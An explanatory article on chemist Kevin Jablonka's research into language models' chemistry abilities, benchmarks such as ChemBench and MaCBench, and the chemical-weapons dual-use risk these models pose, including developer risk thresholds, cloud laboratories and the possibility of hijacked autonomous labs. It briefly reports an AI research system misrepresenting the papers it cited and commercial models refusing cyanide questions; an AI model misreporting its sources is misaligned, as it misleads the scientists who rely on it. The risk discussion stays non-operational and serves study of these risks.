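# Kevin Maik Jablonka on the chemistry abilities of language models and their dual-use risks

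## Who is Kevin Jablonka, and how did he come to work on language models?

Kevin Maik Jablonka is a chemist who leads a research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany. The group works on machine learning for chemistry and materials science, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The group built ChemBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that compares language models with human chemists. Jablonka has also co-written papers on how people could misuse such models.

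Chemistry is a classic example of dual use because the same knowledge and tools can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A model that helps a student plan the synthesis of a painkiller might help someone else plan the synthesis of a poison. How much it would help depends partly on how much chemistry it can do, which chemists are better placed than most to test. The Jena tests therefore matter to people who worry about AI misuse, although the group started them to find out whether its own models were any good at chemistry.

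### Porous materials and scattered data

Jablonka took his doctorate at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, where he worked with Berend Smit in the Laboratory of Molecular Simulation. His early research was on porous materials such as metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), which are crystals built from metal nodes and organic linkers, with cavities that can hold gases. Chemists can combine nodes and linkers in far more ways than any laboratory could try, so researchers in the field turned early to machine learning. Jablonka, Daniele Ongari, Seyed Mohamad Moosavi and Smit surveyed that work in a long 2020 review, *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials*.

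Machine learning needs data, and chemists have little of it in usable form. In 2022 Jablonka, Luc Patiny and Smit argued for changing this in *Making the collective knowledge of chemistry open and machine actionable*. The difficulty lies partly in how chemists write. Jablonka, Ai and colleagues (2023) point out in *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* that one molecule goes by several names, and that whether one stirs "gently" or "strongly" can decide a reaction's outcome. Putting a procedure into a table loses much of this information.

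In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, his account of the work, Jablonka says he started working with language models by trying to predict chemical properties from molecules written as text. Language models can take molecules as input because a chemical notation called SMILES represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for instance, is written CCO.

### Turning a table into questions

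The method is called language-interfaced fine-tuning, or LIFT. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* credits the general idea to Dinh and colleagues, and the chemical version, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, to Jablonka and colleagues. Jablonka's team fine-tuned GPT-3 rather than simply asking it chemical questions, because its training data did not include most of the chemical literature. Jablonka said in EPFL's *GPT-3 transforms chemical research* that GPT-3's answers were "typically limited to what one can find on Wikipedia".

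To illustrate the steps, suppose a chemist has measured how well four molecules dissolve in solvent X, on a scale invented for this example.

| Molecule | SMILES | Solubility (invented) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | CCO | 8.1 | 1 |
| Acetic acid | CC(=O)O | 6.0 | 1 |
| Benzene | c1ccccc1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hexane | CCCCCC | 0.4 | 0 |

The chemist first splits the measurements at their median, here 3.45, and labels everything above it 1 and everything below it 0. Each row then becomes a question with its answer, such as "What is the solubility of CCO in solvent X?" followed by "1". Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to follow each question with the right digit. Finally, the chemist asks about molecules not in the training set, such as propanol (CCCO). If the model produces 1 and the measured value is 5.2, the prediction is correct. Seventeen correct answers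 out of twenty would be an accuracy of 85%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

For comparison, the chemist trains a conventional model on the same four rows and tests it on the same unseen molecules. A common choice is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A random forest needs numbers as input, so someone first has to decide which numbers describe a molecule well. LIFT skips that step, which makes it attractive to chemists who know little about machine learning.

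Jablonka, Philippe Schwaller, Ortega-Guerrero and Smit published their results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 as *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*. The fine-tuned GPT-3 predicted reaction yields and the properties of molecules and materials about as well as conventional models and sometimes better, especially where data were scarce. One task was to predict whether a high-entropy alloy, which mixes several metals, forms a single phase. With 50 training examples, GPT-3 did as well as models trained on more than 1,000, according to Shaastra's *chemistry chatbot*. The researchers also tested it on alloys for which a Google search found no exact match, in case it had seen the answers on the web. They could also run the method in reverse, asking for a molecule with a given property.

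GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the result is of historical interest. It showed that a general model not designed for chemistry could learn a narrow chemical task from a few dozen examples.

### Twenty-two datasets from working laboratories

The 2024 paper used problems that already had good machine-learning solutions. In *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 22 datasets that researchers in many laboratories happened to have. Jablonka was a joint first author. Instead of GPT-3, the team fine-tuned three smaller open models, GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accepting some loss of accuracy so that anybody could reproduce the work. They compared the results with a random forest and with XGBoost, a related method that builds decision trees one after another.

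The best language model beat the conventional models in more than 80% of the cases. For a reaction between tetrazines and alkenes, a language model trained on 500 examples sorted reactants by their energy barrier with 94% accuracy, compared with 89% for the random forest and 91% for XGBoost. The comparison slightly favours the language models because it sets the best of three against the best of two conventional models, and many of the margins were as narrow as this one. Conventional models won most often on data about whole devices and processes, where the team suspected that the language models' original training text was of little help.

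Some of the successes had little to do with chemical knowledge. In one task, Llama predicted whether imaginary polymers, written as strings of twenty letters, each A or B, would stick strongly to a surface. It scored 96%. It could not have learned the answers from the web, so it must have found the pattern in the strings themselves. GPT-J predicted with 95% accuracy which proteins tend to separate into droplets. When the team shuffled the letters of each protein's sequence, a model trained on the shuffled strings still reached 86%. GPT-J had therefore relied mostly on the proportion of each amino acid and only a little on their order.

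Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sorted molecules into high and low melting points correctly half of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-J fine-tuned on SMILES was correct 69% of the time, a modest improvement.

The method failed on a platinum-catalysed rearrangement. The dataset held only 16 experiments, and the measurements were probably noisy because neither the starting material nor the product was very stable. No adjustment of the training settings produced a useful model. On a set of 25 attempts to synthesise MOFs, the models at first could not produce a 0 or a 1, but after more passes through the data they averaged 89%. However, training used 20 of the 25 rows, leaving only five for testing, so a single error lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

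Unbalanced data caused a different problem. Chemists usually want the rare top performer, but a model trained on few good examples can score well by always predicting "poor". For a desalination plant, GPT-J predicted one design measure with 80% accuracy on unbalanced data, the same score as a constant guess. In a set of nickel catalysts, only 3.8% counted as good. The team had to discard most of the poor ones to balance the training set, and accuracy was 79%, compared with 88% for the easier task of splitting the catalysts at the median. With 77 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide, the model did no better than guessing on the most active samples.

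Van Herck and colleagues suggest starting with a broad definition of "good" and narrowing it as more data come in. They also repeat the 2022 argument that chemists would have to change how they report data, because journals mostly publish successes and a model learns at least as much from failures.

### A day and a half of prototypes

While the GPT-3 work was still a preprint, Jablonka and others organised an online hackathon. Participants from 22 institutions in eight countries had a day and a half to build working prototypes in teams. Jablonka and colleagues describe fourteen of the projects.

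One team used a language model to predict the strength of concrete mixes from ten examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. The predictions were about as good as those of one standard statistical method and worse than those of a random forest. When the team added a rule of thumb in plain English, that a high ratio of water to cement reduces strength, the language model's predictions became better than the random forest's. Engineers have many such rules, which are hard to include in a conventional model.

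Another team tested LIFT on a large dataset instead. It fine-tuned models on 117,232 molecules to predict atomisation energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. The best typical error was about 1 electronvolt, compared with about 0.02 for a specialised model. The error fell to 0.03 when the model predicted only the difference between a calculation that takes little computing time and one that takes much more, but specialised models that used the same method were still several times more accurate. Fine-tuned language models thus seem to have their advantage on small datasets, as the 2024 paper had proposed.

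A third project, MAPI-LLM, was an early agent, meaning a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. It answered questions about materials by querying the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties. For example, a user could ask for a compound's band gap if the compound is not a metal, and MAPI-LLM was meant to check whether it is a metal before looking up the band gap. If the database had no entry, the program collected data on similar materials and had the language model estimate the missing value.

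These projects were demonstrations. Most teams did not measure how well their tools worked, and the journal, *Digital Discovery*, did not review the soundness of each project. The speed impressed the organisers, since some of the prototypes would previously have taken months to program. They also observed that every project supplied the chemistry through the prompt or fine-tuning, rather than relying on knowledge already in the model. They saw no good way to compare models that draw on context, free text or tools, because no benchmarks for this existed.

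### ChemNLP and the ChemPile

If the models knew little chemistry, they could be taught more of it from the start. Jablonka's work on property prediction had brought him into contact with Michael Pieler, a member of the open research community OpenBioML. Together they launched ChemNLP, a project to train chemical foundation models (large models meant as a base for many later uses) in the open. At the hackathon, Pieler had used a language model to reword LIFT's question templates so that models trained on them would not overfit to a single phrasing. Varied templates became a large part of ChemNLP.

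Its main product is a dataset called the ChemPile. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *ChemPile*, in May 2025. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year contains 77.0 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and takes up 257 gigabytes.

| Subset | What it holds | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT | Tables of chemical data rewritten as text | 29.4 billion |
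| Code | Programs for simulation and analysis | 18.0 billion |
| mLIFT | The same kind of data with images and several notations | 15.0 billion |
| Paper | Articles, abstracts and preprints | 14.1 billion |
| Instruction | Conversations a model wrote from other subsets | 396 million |
| Education | Textbooks, lectures and Olympiad problems | 130 million |
| Reasoning | Forum answers and worked solutions by models | 20.0 million |
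| Caption | Textbook images with descriptions | 10.3 million |

More than half of the tokens come from Jablonka's original idea of turning tables into sentences. Chemists wrote 1,636 templates for this, and at least one other expert checked each contribution. Textbooks and lectures make up less than 0.2% of the tokens. A program selected the chemistry papers. It scored about 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it let in some irrelevant papers and missed some relevant ones.

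As a trial, Mirza and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on samples of up to 100 million tokens from the ChemPile. Its ChemBench score improved by 9%, making it the best model of its size on that test at the time. Because the trial used only a small part of the data, it does not show what a model trained on all of it could do.

The preprint does not discuss misuse or dual use. It does cover chemical safety in the everyday sense, because the dataset includes safety data sheets, which list a substance's hazards and the precautions for handling it. Mirza and colleagues describe filters that select for chemistry and remove text such as reference lists and e-mail addresses, but they mention none that removes dangerous procedures. The only warning under "Personal and Sensitive Information" in the documentation is about the names of authors and users. Much of the material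 was already public, so the dataset may add little for someone with bad intentions, but the preprint contains no estimate of this.

Jablonka was aware of the subject by then. The 2023 hackathon article had called for a discussion of safe use, and Van Herck and colleagues disclose that he had been a contractor in OpenAI's red-teaming network, whose members test models by trying to make them fail or cause harm. He and his co-authors discuss dangerous chemical knowledge in other papers.

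ChemNLP meanwhile had a more immediate problem: how to evaluate its model. Jablonka and Pieler wanted to train a general-purpose model, one that handles many tasks it was not specifically trained for, and nobody can test such a model on every possible task. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka recalls that they looked for an existing benchmark and found none that suited them. He was then finishing his doctorate and setting up his own group. After conversations with Schwaller, the group's new members began collecting chemistry questions and reviewing them every day.

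## How do language models compare with human chemists?

Jablonka's group turned the questions it collected into a benchmark called ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) describe in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. It has 2,788 questions with answers. They gathered 1,039 of these by hand, many from university exams and exercise sheets, and generated the other 1,749 with programs that drew on chemical data. At least two scientists besides the contributor reviewed each question. The models in the paper date from 2024, so their scores are out of date.

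### How the test works

Most of the questions (2,544) are multiple choice. The rest are open-ended, such as those that ask for a number. Some questions require only knowledge, and others calculation or several steps of reasoning. The group also tested chemical intuition with 1,000 pairs of molecules from an earlier study, in which chemists at a drug company had chosen the molecule in each pair that they would rather pursue.

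A program sends each question to the model with an instruction to put the answer between two markers. Pattern-matching rules then pick out the letter or number, converting words such as "one" to digits. If the rules fail, a second language model reads the reply. Jablonka recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that scientific notation and Roman numerals caused many problems at this stage. A partly correct answer scores zero. Because the program needs only the final text, it can test agents as well as plain models.

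To find out what a good score would be, the group asked 19 chemists to answer ChemBench-Mini, a subset of 236 questions that leaves out the intuition questions. The chemists worked on a website that drew the molecules, and they could not skip questions. For part of the test they could use tools such as web search and chemical drawing software, but not language models or other people's help. The models had no tools, except for two agents, one of which, PaperQA2, could search the scientific literature.

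### The scores of 2024

The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best human. Many other models beat the human average, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, whose weights are public, came close to the leading commercial ones. The two agents did worse than the best models, as Jablonka told the University of Jena's Körner in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*. Searching papers did not make up for the facts the models lacked. Mirza and colleagues think this is because such facts are mostly in specialised databases such as PubChem, where the human volunteers looked them up.

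The models did badly on some questions that chemists consider basic, such as how many signals a molecule gives in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. Hydrogen atoms with different surroundings give separate signals. Benzene and ethanol both have six hydrogen atoms, but benzene gives one signal because all six are equivalent, while ethanol gives three. On these questions, o1-preview was right only 22% of the time. The comparison with humans is uneven, since the chemists saw a drawing of each molecule, which makes symmetry easy to spot, and the models saw only a SMILES string, such as c1ccccc1 for benzene.

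Mirza and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse on more complex molecules, as one would expect if the models worked out each answer from the structure. They found no such correlation, and suspect that the models relied instead on how closely a molecule resembled those in their training data.

Scores on toxicity and safety were low overall but varied with the type of question. GPT-4 scored 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% on a sample of questions from the certification exam under Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance. Both scores were enough to pass, while the human volunteers scored 3%. Guessing on ordinary four-option questions would give a higher score than that, so the strict marking probably explains part of the human result. The models' safety scores may also be slightly too low, because commercial models sometimes refuse questions about substances such as cyanides.

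On the drug chemists' preferences, the models often did no better than chance.

### Confidence and calibration

Wrong answers do less harm if the model states low confidence in them. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

| Model (invented) | Stated confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| A | 30% | 50 | 15 |
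| B | 90% | 100 | 60 |

Model A is well calibrated. A chemist who checks only its low-confidence answers will catch 35 of its 40 errors. Model B is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and because it gives every answer the same confidence, the chemist cannot tell which ones to check. The two models would score the same on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

Mirza and colleagues asked several models to rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. Most were poorly calibrated, meaning that their share of correct answers did not rise with the rating. On seven questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a rating of 1 to the only one it answered correctly and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong. Seven questions is a very small sample, but users need the ratings to be higher for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better calibrated on average, but its ratings for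 right and wrong answers about hazard labels were nearly the same.

Jablonka told Körner that the models' overconfidence was particularly noticeable on questions about chemical structures, such as predicting NMR spectra. The human chemists hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions. Jablonka warned that a model that is confidently wrong could cause trouble in sensitive research.

### Were the models "superhuman"?

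In his account of the work, Jablonka calls the models "superhuman" on these tests. *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, an early Chemistry World report on the preprint, questioned whether the models were really better chemists than humans.

The comparison depends partly on who the humans were. Of the 16 who gave their background, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree, one had a bachelor's degree, and only two were beyond their first postdoctoral position, although Körner describes the group as experienced experts. Each participant also had to answer questions from across chemistry. A specialist with decades of experience would probably have done much better within their own field, but perhaps not across all fields. A fair summary is that the best models of 2024 knew more examinable chemistry than a typical doctoral student in Jena.

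Exam questions also leave out much of what chemists do. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, the group's 2025 review, describes how chemistry relies on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down, such as troubleshooting an experiment or anticipating problems from past experience. ChemBench contains no laboratory work, and someone else has already chosen each problem and made sure it has an answer.

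Jablonka would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as the others in exams, so he concluded that research groups should perhaps be as eager to use the models. But he also doubted the exams themselves, asking, "What's the purpose of these questions if AI can solve them so easily?" Mirza and colleagues likewise write that the results perhaps reveal more about the limits of the questions than about the models.

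### MaCBench and the use of images

Chemists also read plots, photographs and instrument output, none of which ChemBench tested. The group therefore built MaCBench with researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) reports MaCBench results for four models that accept images as well as text: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The tasks follow the order of a research project, from extracting data from publications to understanding experiments and then interpreting results. The team made many of the images itself, for example by building and photographing laboratory set-ups.

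Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in all three areas. The four models' average scores show a wide gap between recognising things and reasoning about them.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count the elements in a crystal structure | 85% |
| Match a hand-drawn molecule to its SMILES | 80% |
| Recognise laboratory equipment | 77% |
| Find the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 74% |
| Reason about laboratory set-ups, such as which of two is more hazardous | 46% |
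| Interpret mass and NMR spectra | 35% |
| Rank the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 28% |
| Say how two isomers (same atoms, different arrangement) are related | 24% |

Guessing would have given about 14% on the isomers, so the models were hardly better than chance at a task that requires reasoning in three dimensions. Accuracy was 46 percentage points lower when the models had to rank the peaks in an image than when they had to find the highest peak in the same image, which takes fewer steps. When Alampara and colleagues gave the models the same information as text instead of an image, accuracy rose in every comparison. The models could evidently do some of the reasoning but had trouble reading the information from the images.

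The team also looked for signs of memorisation by counting the Google results for each crystal structure. The models were more often right about structures with more results, even when the task was to count the elements, which requires only looking at the picture. Alampara and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching rather than reasoning. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because well-known crystals may also be simpler.

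### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Clever Materials*, a paper he wrote alone, Jablonka (2026) addresses the worry that a high score may not reflect any chemistry. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. The paper is about conventional machine learning, not language models.

Research groups specialise. If one laboratory is known for very stable MOFs, a program that recognises that laboratory's materials can predict "stable" without having learned anything about stability. To test for this, Jablonka trained one program to predict a property directly from a material's chemical description. A second program guessed the publication's authors, journal and year from the same description, and a third predicted the property from those guesses alone. If the third program does about as well as the first, the first program's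 accuracy is not evidence that it has learned chemistry.

Jablonka applied the method to five datasets. The direct program was 92.3% accurate at picking out the top tenth of MOFs by thermal stability, compared with 90.1% for the program using guessed bibliography. For the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells, their accuracies were 89.9% and 90.0%. The effect was weaker for the stability of MOFs when solvent is removed and for the colour of light-emitting molecules. It was absent for battery capacity, where the bibliographic program did no better than always predicting the average.

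When only a tenth of the materials count as "top", a program that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time, so the solar-cell result may show only that neither program learned much. Jablonka used a weaker baseline, random guessing in those same proportions, which would be right about 82% of the time. He acknowledges that the effect depends on the measure and that for thermal stability it shrinks or disappears under others. His practical advice, which does not depend on the exact figures, is to test models on research groups or years absent from the training data and to treat a high score as ambiguous until somebody has ruled out such shortcuts.

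### What newer models can do

Models have since become much better at handling molecular structures. For *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry. Older models scored 3% to 7%. Three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 50% to 57% without tools. They could also turn SMILES strings into systematic chemical names, which earlier models could not. Runcie later ran the test on GPT-5 and found another substantial improvement in reading SMILES.

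Language models can be good at editing a molecule's structure but poor at predicting how the molecule behaves. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which cites Jablonka's paper on shortcuts, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The models were given a known molecule and a description in words of a change that would turn it into another, and they wrote the new structure correctly in 86% to 100% of cases. They scored only 51.5% to 57.4% when predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme called BACE, even when given its structure (random guessing would score about 50%). Their predictions of reaction yields were off by at least 32 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for guessing the mean every time.

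Su and colleagues then told the models whether the original molecule was active. Claude Opus 4.8 apparently just copied that label to the other molecule, since it was right about every pair in which both molecules behaved alike and wrong about every pair in which they differed. Copying is a reasonable guess because similar molecules often do behave alike, but it fails for half of the pairs in this test. The models also had not been fine-tuned on the task, and fine-tuning was what made Jablonka's early predictions with GPT-3 work.

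Even the models of late 2026 tend to select too many answers. *FrontierMat* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about materials research, some of which have several correct options. When general-purpose models answered such questions incorrectly, 83% of their answers included at least one option that the original study did not support. Claude Opus 5.5 chose 3.03 options on average, compared with 2.33 in the reference answers. GPT-6 Astra was more cautious and omitted correct options on 30% of the problems. Choosing too many options differs from overconfidence, but it would cause a similar problem for a chemist relying on the answers.

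### A Jena system for reading spectra

In June 2026 Jablonka's group presented SECS (Structure Elucidation from Chemical Spectra), a system for the kind of data that the models in ChemBench had failed on. Adrian Mirza was first author, with Luc Patiny and Jablonka as co-authors. SECS is a specialised system, not a general language model, so its success does not show that chatbots can read spectra.

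SECS starts from a measured spectrum and proposes the molecule that produced it. It maps spectra and structures into a shared mathematical space, where a molecule lies close to its own spectrum. The program first retrieves the closest molecules from PubChem. It then adds or removes atoms and bonds, keeps the changes that improve the match, and repeats until it has a ranked list of candidates. *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, the team's own account, reports that few raw experimental spectra were openly available for training. The researchers therefore simulated spectra, added noise and impurities to make them realistic, and then fine-tuned the program on measurements from their own laboratory.

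Jablonka told Körner in *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes* that SECS ranked the correct structure first in more than 80% of cases in a benchmark with several types of spectra. The team also compared SECS with three doctoral students and three NMR experts on 20 molecules. It performed about as well as they did and beat one of the experts. This was a small pilot, but its human baseline is stronger than ChemBench's because half of the participants were specialists in the task. Mirza recommends using SECS for a second opinion, not as a replacement for a chemist.

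### Can agents do research on their own?

The Jena team considers SECS a step towards autonomous laboratories, partly because an automated laboratory that cannot interpret its own measurements needs constant human help. The group has otherwise been cautious about autonomy. Alampara and colleagues concluded from MaCBench that the models were promising as assistants but could not yet reason autonomously as scientists. The models had weaknesses at every stage of the work, so fixing a single bottleneck would not be enough. The 2025 review describes many applications as prototypes. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka suggests a more specific job for agents, as "devil's advocates" that look for other explanations of a model's success.

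Agents have advanced quickly since then. In 2023, automated laboratories at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon could plan or carry out syntheses, but scientists had to supply the idea. In October 2026, Google DeepMind and the company Molecule.one asked an AI system to come up with the idea itself. They combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for chemical research, which includes a robotic laboratory. The Ukrainian news article *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Syzov, 2026) gives a detailed chronology.

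The researchers began on 2 October with general guidance, as a professor might advise a doctoral student. They suggested looking at promising new reagents and required that all steps take place in one vessel. Within three days the system had proposed joining two common types of starting material, amines and aldehydes, and then deleting the nitrogen atom between them to leave a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain the resulting pattern. In half an hour Maria planned 384 experiments, which human chemists adjusted before the robots ran them.

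The first round largely failed. The nitrogen stayed in place, and human chemists had to run further tests to find out why. Two ingredients present in almost all of the experiments were incompatible, which neither the humans nor the AI had noticed. One experiment that left out one of these ingredients had worked. The chemists did more experiments by hand and told the system to replace that ingredient, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. In a later run of the complete one-vessel process, six of seven attempts succeeded. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting materials.

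Molecule.one says Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" a new process in 31 days. The companies call the work "near-autonomous". The AI had the idea, planned most of the experiments and analysed the results, but people found the fault that had stopped the project. They also reported that the AI had misrepresented some of the papers it cited. Still, no exam question tests this kind of open-ended research, and it goes well beyond what the Jena group saw in the models of 2024.

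The laboratory was part of the achievement. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said the company had designed it for AI models because many steps in an ordinary laboratory are designed for humans. A model working there does not have to judge from a photograph whether a set-up is safe, which was one of the tasks that the models tested in MaCBench did poorly.

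## What do Jablonka and his co-authors say about dangerous chemical knowledge?

Jablonka and eight co-authors discuss misuse most fully in the safety chapter of their review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*. They posted the review as a preprint in 2025 and published a shorter, partly rewritten version of the chapter in the journal *Chemical Reviews* in February 2026.

The preprint's safety chapter opens with the public statement in which hundreds of AI researchers ranked the existential risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jablonka and his co-authors then turn to a nearer danger, writing that general-purpose models alone may not create new chemical risks but can amplify existing ones by making hazardous knowledge easier to find and use.

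In the standard example of dual use, which predates ChatGPT, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a commercial program that proposes drug molecules and changed its scoring to favour toxicity. The altered program generated tens of thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity, including relatives of known chemical weapons. These were only predictions, and Jablonka and co-authors note that making such compounds takes expertise, controlled ingredients and equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state groups.

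### Equipment, reagents and tacit knowledge

A chemist who has a written procedure for a poison still needs laboratory equipment, ingredients that may be scarce or legally controlled, and tacit knowledge to make it. Jablonka and co-authors consider tacit knowledge the most critical of these. Chemists usually pass it on by word of mouth and may think some of it too trivial to write down, so a model cannot learn all of it from text. The preprint cites He and colleagues, who showed that language models could produce routes to an explosive and a nerve agent. But the law tightly controls the nerve agent's ingredients, and a novice cannot easily get into a suitable laboratory. Jablonka and co-authors concluded in 2025 that the risks "might remain manageable with proactive safeguards".

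They still warn against complacency. Practical controls can fail, and a red-teaming exercise had already got round some of them. A model that lowers one barrier only slightly may also help a determined attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three independent barriers and one would-be attacker in ten gets past each. One in a thousand then gets past all three. If a model doubles the share who get past one barrier, the share who succeed also doubles, to two in a thousand. The gain is largest for groups that already have the equipment and ingredients and lack only the skill.

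The published chapter is less reassuring than the preprint. In it, Jablonka and his co-authors write that equipment, reagents and expertise "currently limit risks", but that models are "progressively overcoming these barriers".

### How long will tacit knowledge remain a barrier?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban on such weapons, appointed 15 experts to study AI during 2025. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), the subgroup on synthesis and automation saw limited immediate risk that September. Its members agreed that automated laboratories still served mainly research and development. Making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, for reasons of cost, safety and scale.

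The experts' final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), places more emphasis on how the barrier is weakening. In the past, anyone trying to make a chemical weapon illicitly needed long experience of troubleshooting, optimisation and scaling up. AI tools can now suggest routes, reagents and reaction conditions, and automation may "deskill" complex tasks. The experts therefore expect that tacit knowledge may offer less protection in future.

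The two findings are compatible, since one describes the situation in 2025 and the other describes a trend. But tacit knowledge covers several abilities, and some may stop being a barrier sooner than others. A model can learn from published data to choose reaction conditions, and a robot can do work that requires a steady hand. Working out why an experiment has failed seems harder to automate. In the Google DeepMind and Molecule.one project, human chemists had to find the fault that had stopped the work.

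Also at the September meeting, Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals described software that guides non-expert staff step by step through a synthesis that experts have designed. The American company makes medicines close to where patients need them, and is also developing camera systems to check that workers use the right materials and carry out the right actions. According to OPCW, experts at the meeting discussed the dual-use potential of such guidance. The guidance reduces the expertise needed at the bench, but they noted that the initial design still requires expertise.

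The final report's evidence for deskilling comes from literature reviews, partly on synthetic biology, rather than from trials with untrained people. That evidence is reason enough to watch the trend, but it doesn't show how far deskilling has gone.

### Laboratories at a distance

Automation could also weaken the other two barriers. The OPCW distinguishes cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and the operator's machines carry them out, from self-driving laboratories, where software also chooses the experiments. Some laboratories are both. The think tank RAND has identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories.

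A customer of a cloud laboratory needs no equipment and never touches the ingredients. Authorities have traditionally looked for chemical weapons programmes partly by watching who buys chemicals and equipment, and the OPCW's experts warn that this may now give only a partial picture. They recommend more attention to digital controls, such as checking customers' identities, screening submitted jobs and keeping logs. According to a policy review they cite, the safety and security concerns are manageable if laboratories have clear human accountability and strong cybersecurity. Cloud laboratories may help in one respect, because the operator can refuse a suspicious order, whereas nobody supervises a private laboratory.

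Jablonka and his co-authors worry more that an outsider could take control of an autonomous laboratory and make it produce hazardous compounds, which checks on paying customers would not prevent. They cite a projection that AI systems would reach superhuman hacking ability by 2027, while many laboratories remain poorly secured. Models have improved at hacking since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

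### What do developers report now?

The preprint relied mainly on the companies that build the models for evidence of how much they help an attacker. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students through five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. It found that a lack of expertise or laboratory access held people back more than a lack of information. OpenAI later rated its Deep Research system as medium risk. The system gave modest help with troubleshooting and tacit knowledge but fell short of an expert. Jablonka and his co-authors interpreted Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 the same way, as evidence that physical barriers remained.

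Those models are now out of date, and Anthropic's recent judgements are less comforting. The company uses two thresholds, each covering both chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, a CB-1 model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy known weapons.

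Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model that does not reach CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are the most likely to already have equipment and ingredients. Anthropic also puts Opus 5 in CB-1, and R&D World reports the same of Fable 5.1. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

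The need for tacit knowledge was supposed to stop people with a basic technical background. If Anthropic is right, the reassurance given in 2025 no longer holds for the strongest models unless their safeguards work.

These judgements are weaker evidence about chemistry than they may seem, because they cover both chemical and biological weapons. In the newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, a model has to design RNA sequences, which is a biology task. osint4cbrne complains in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that safety tests of the leading models measure biological risk in detail and mostly leave out chemical weapons.

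Jablonka and co-authors face the same difficulty, since the company studies they discuss in detail are about biology and they extend the results to chemistry by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for access to information but weaker for the scale of harm. In the discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author agrees that a pathogen can multiply by spreading from person to person. The harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody makes and releases. Equipment and ingredients would therefore remain important barriers to a large chemical attack even if a model supplied all the skill.

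### The malicious user and the uninformed one

Most people who ask a model about dangerous chemicals do not want to hurt anyone. Jablonka and co-authors distinguish malicious users from uninformed ones, such as a chemistry undergraduate who cannot tell that an answer is wrong or dangerous. Mirza and colleagues had raised the concern about uninformed users in the ChemBench paper. Students might use a chatbot to prepare an experiment, and members of the public might ask whether a product is safe. Unlike experts, they may be unable to judge the answer, and an overconfident model gives them no warning that it may be wrong.

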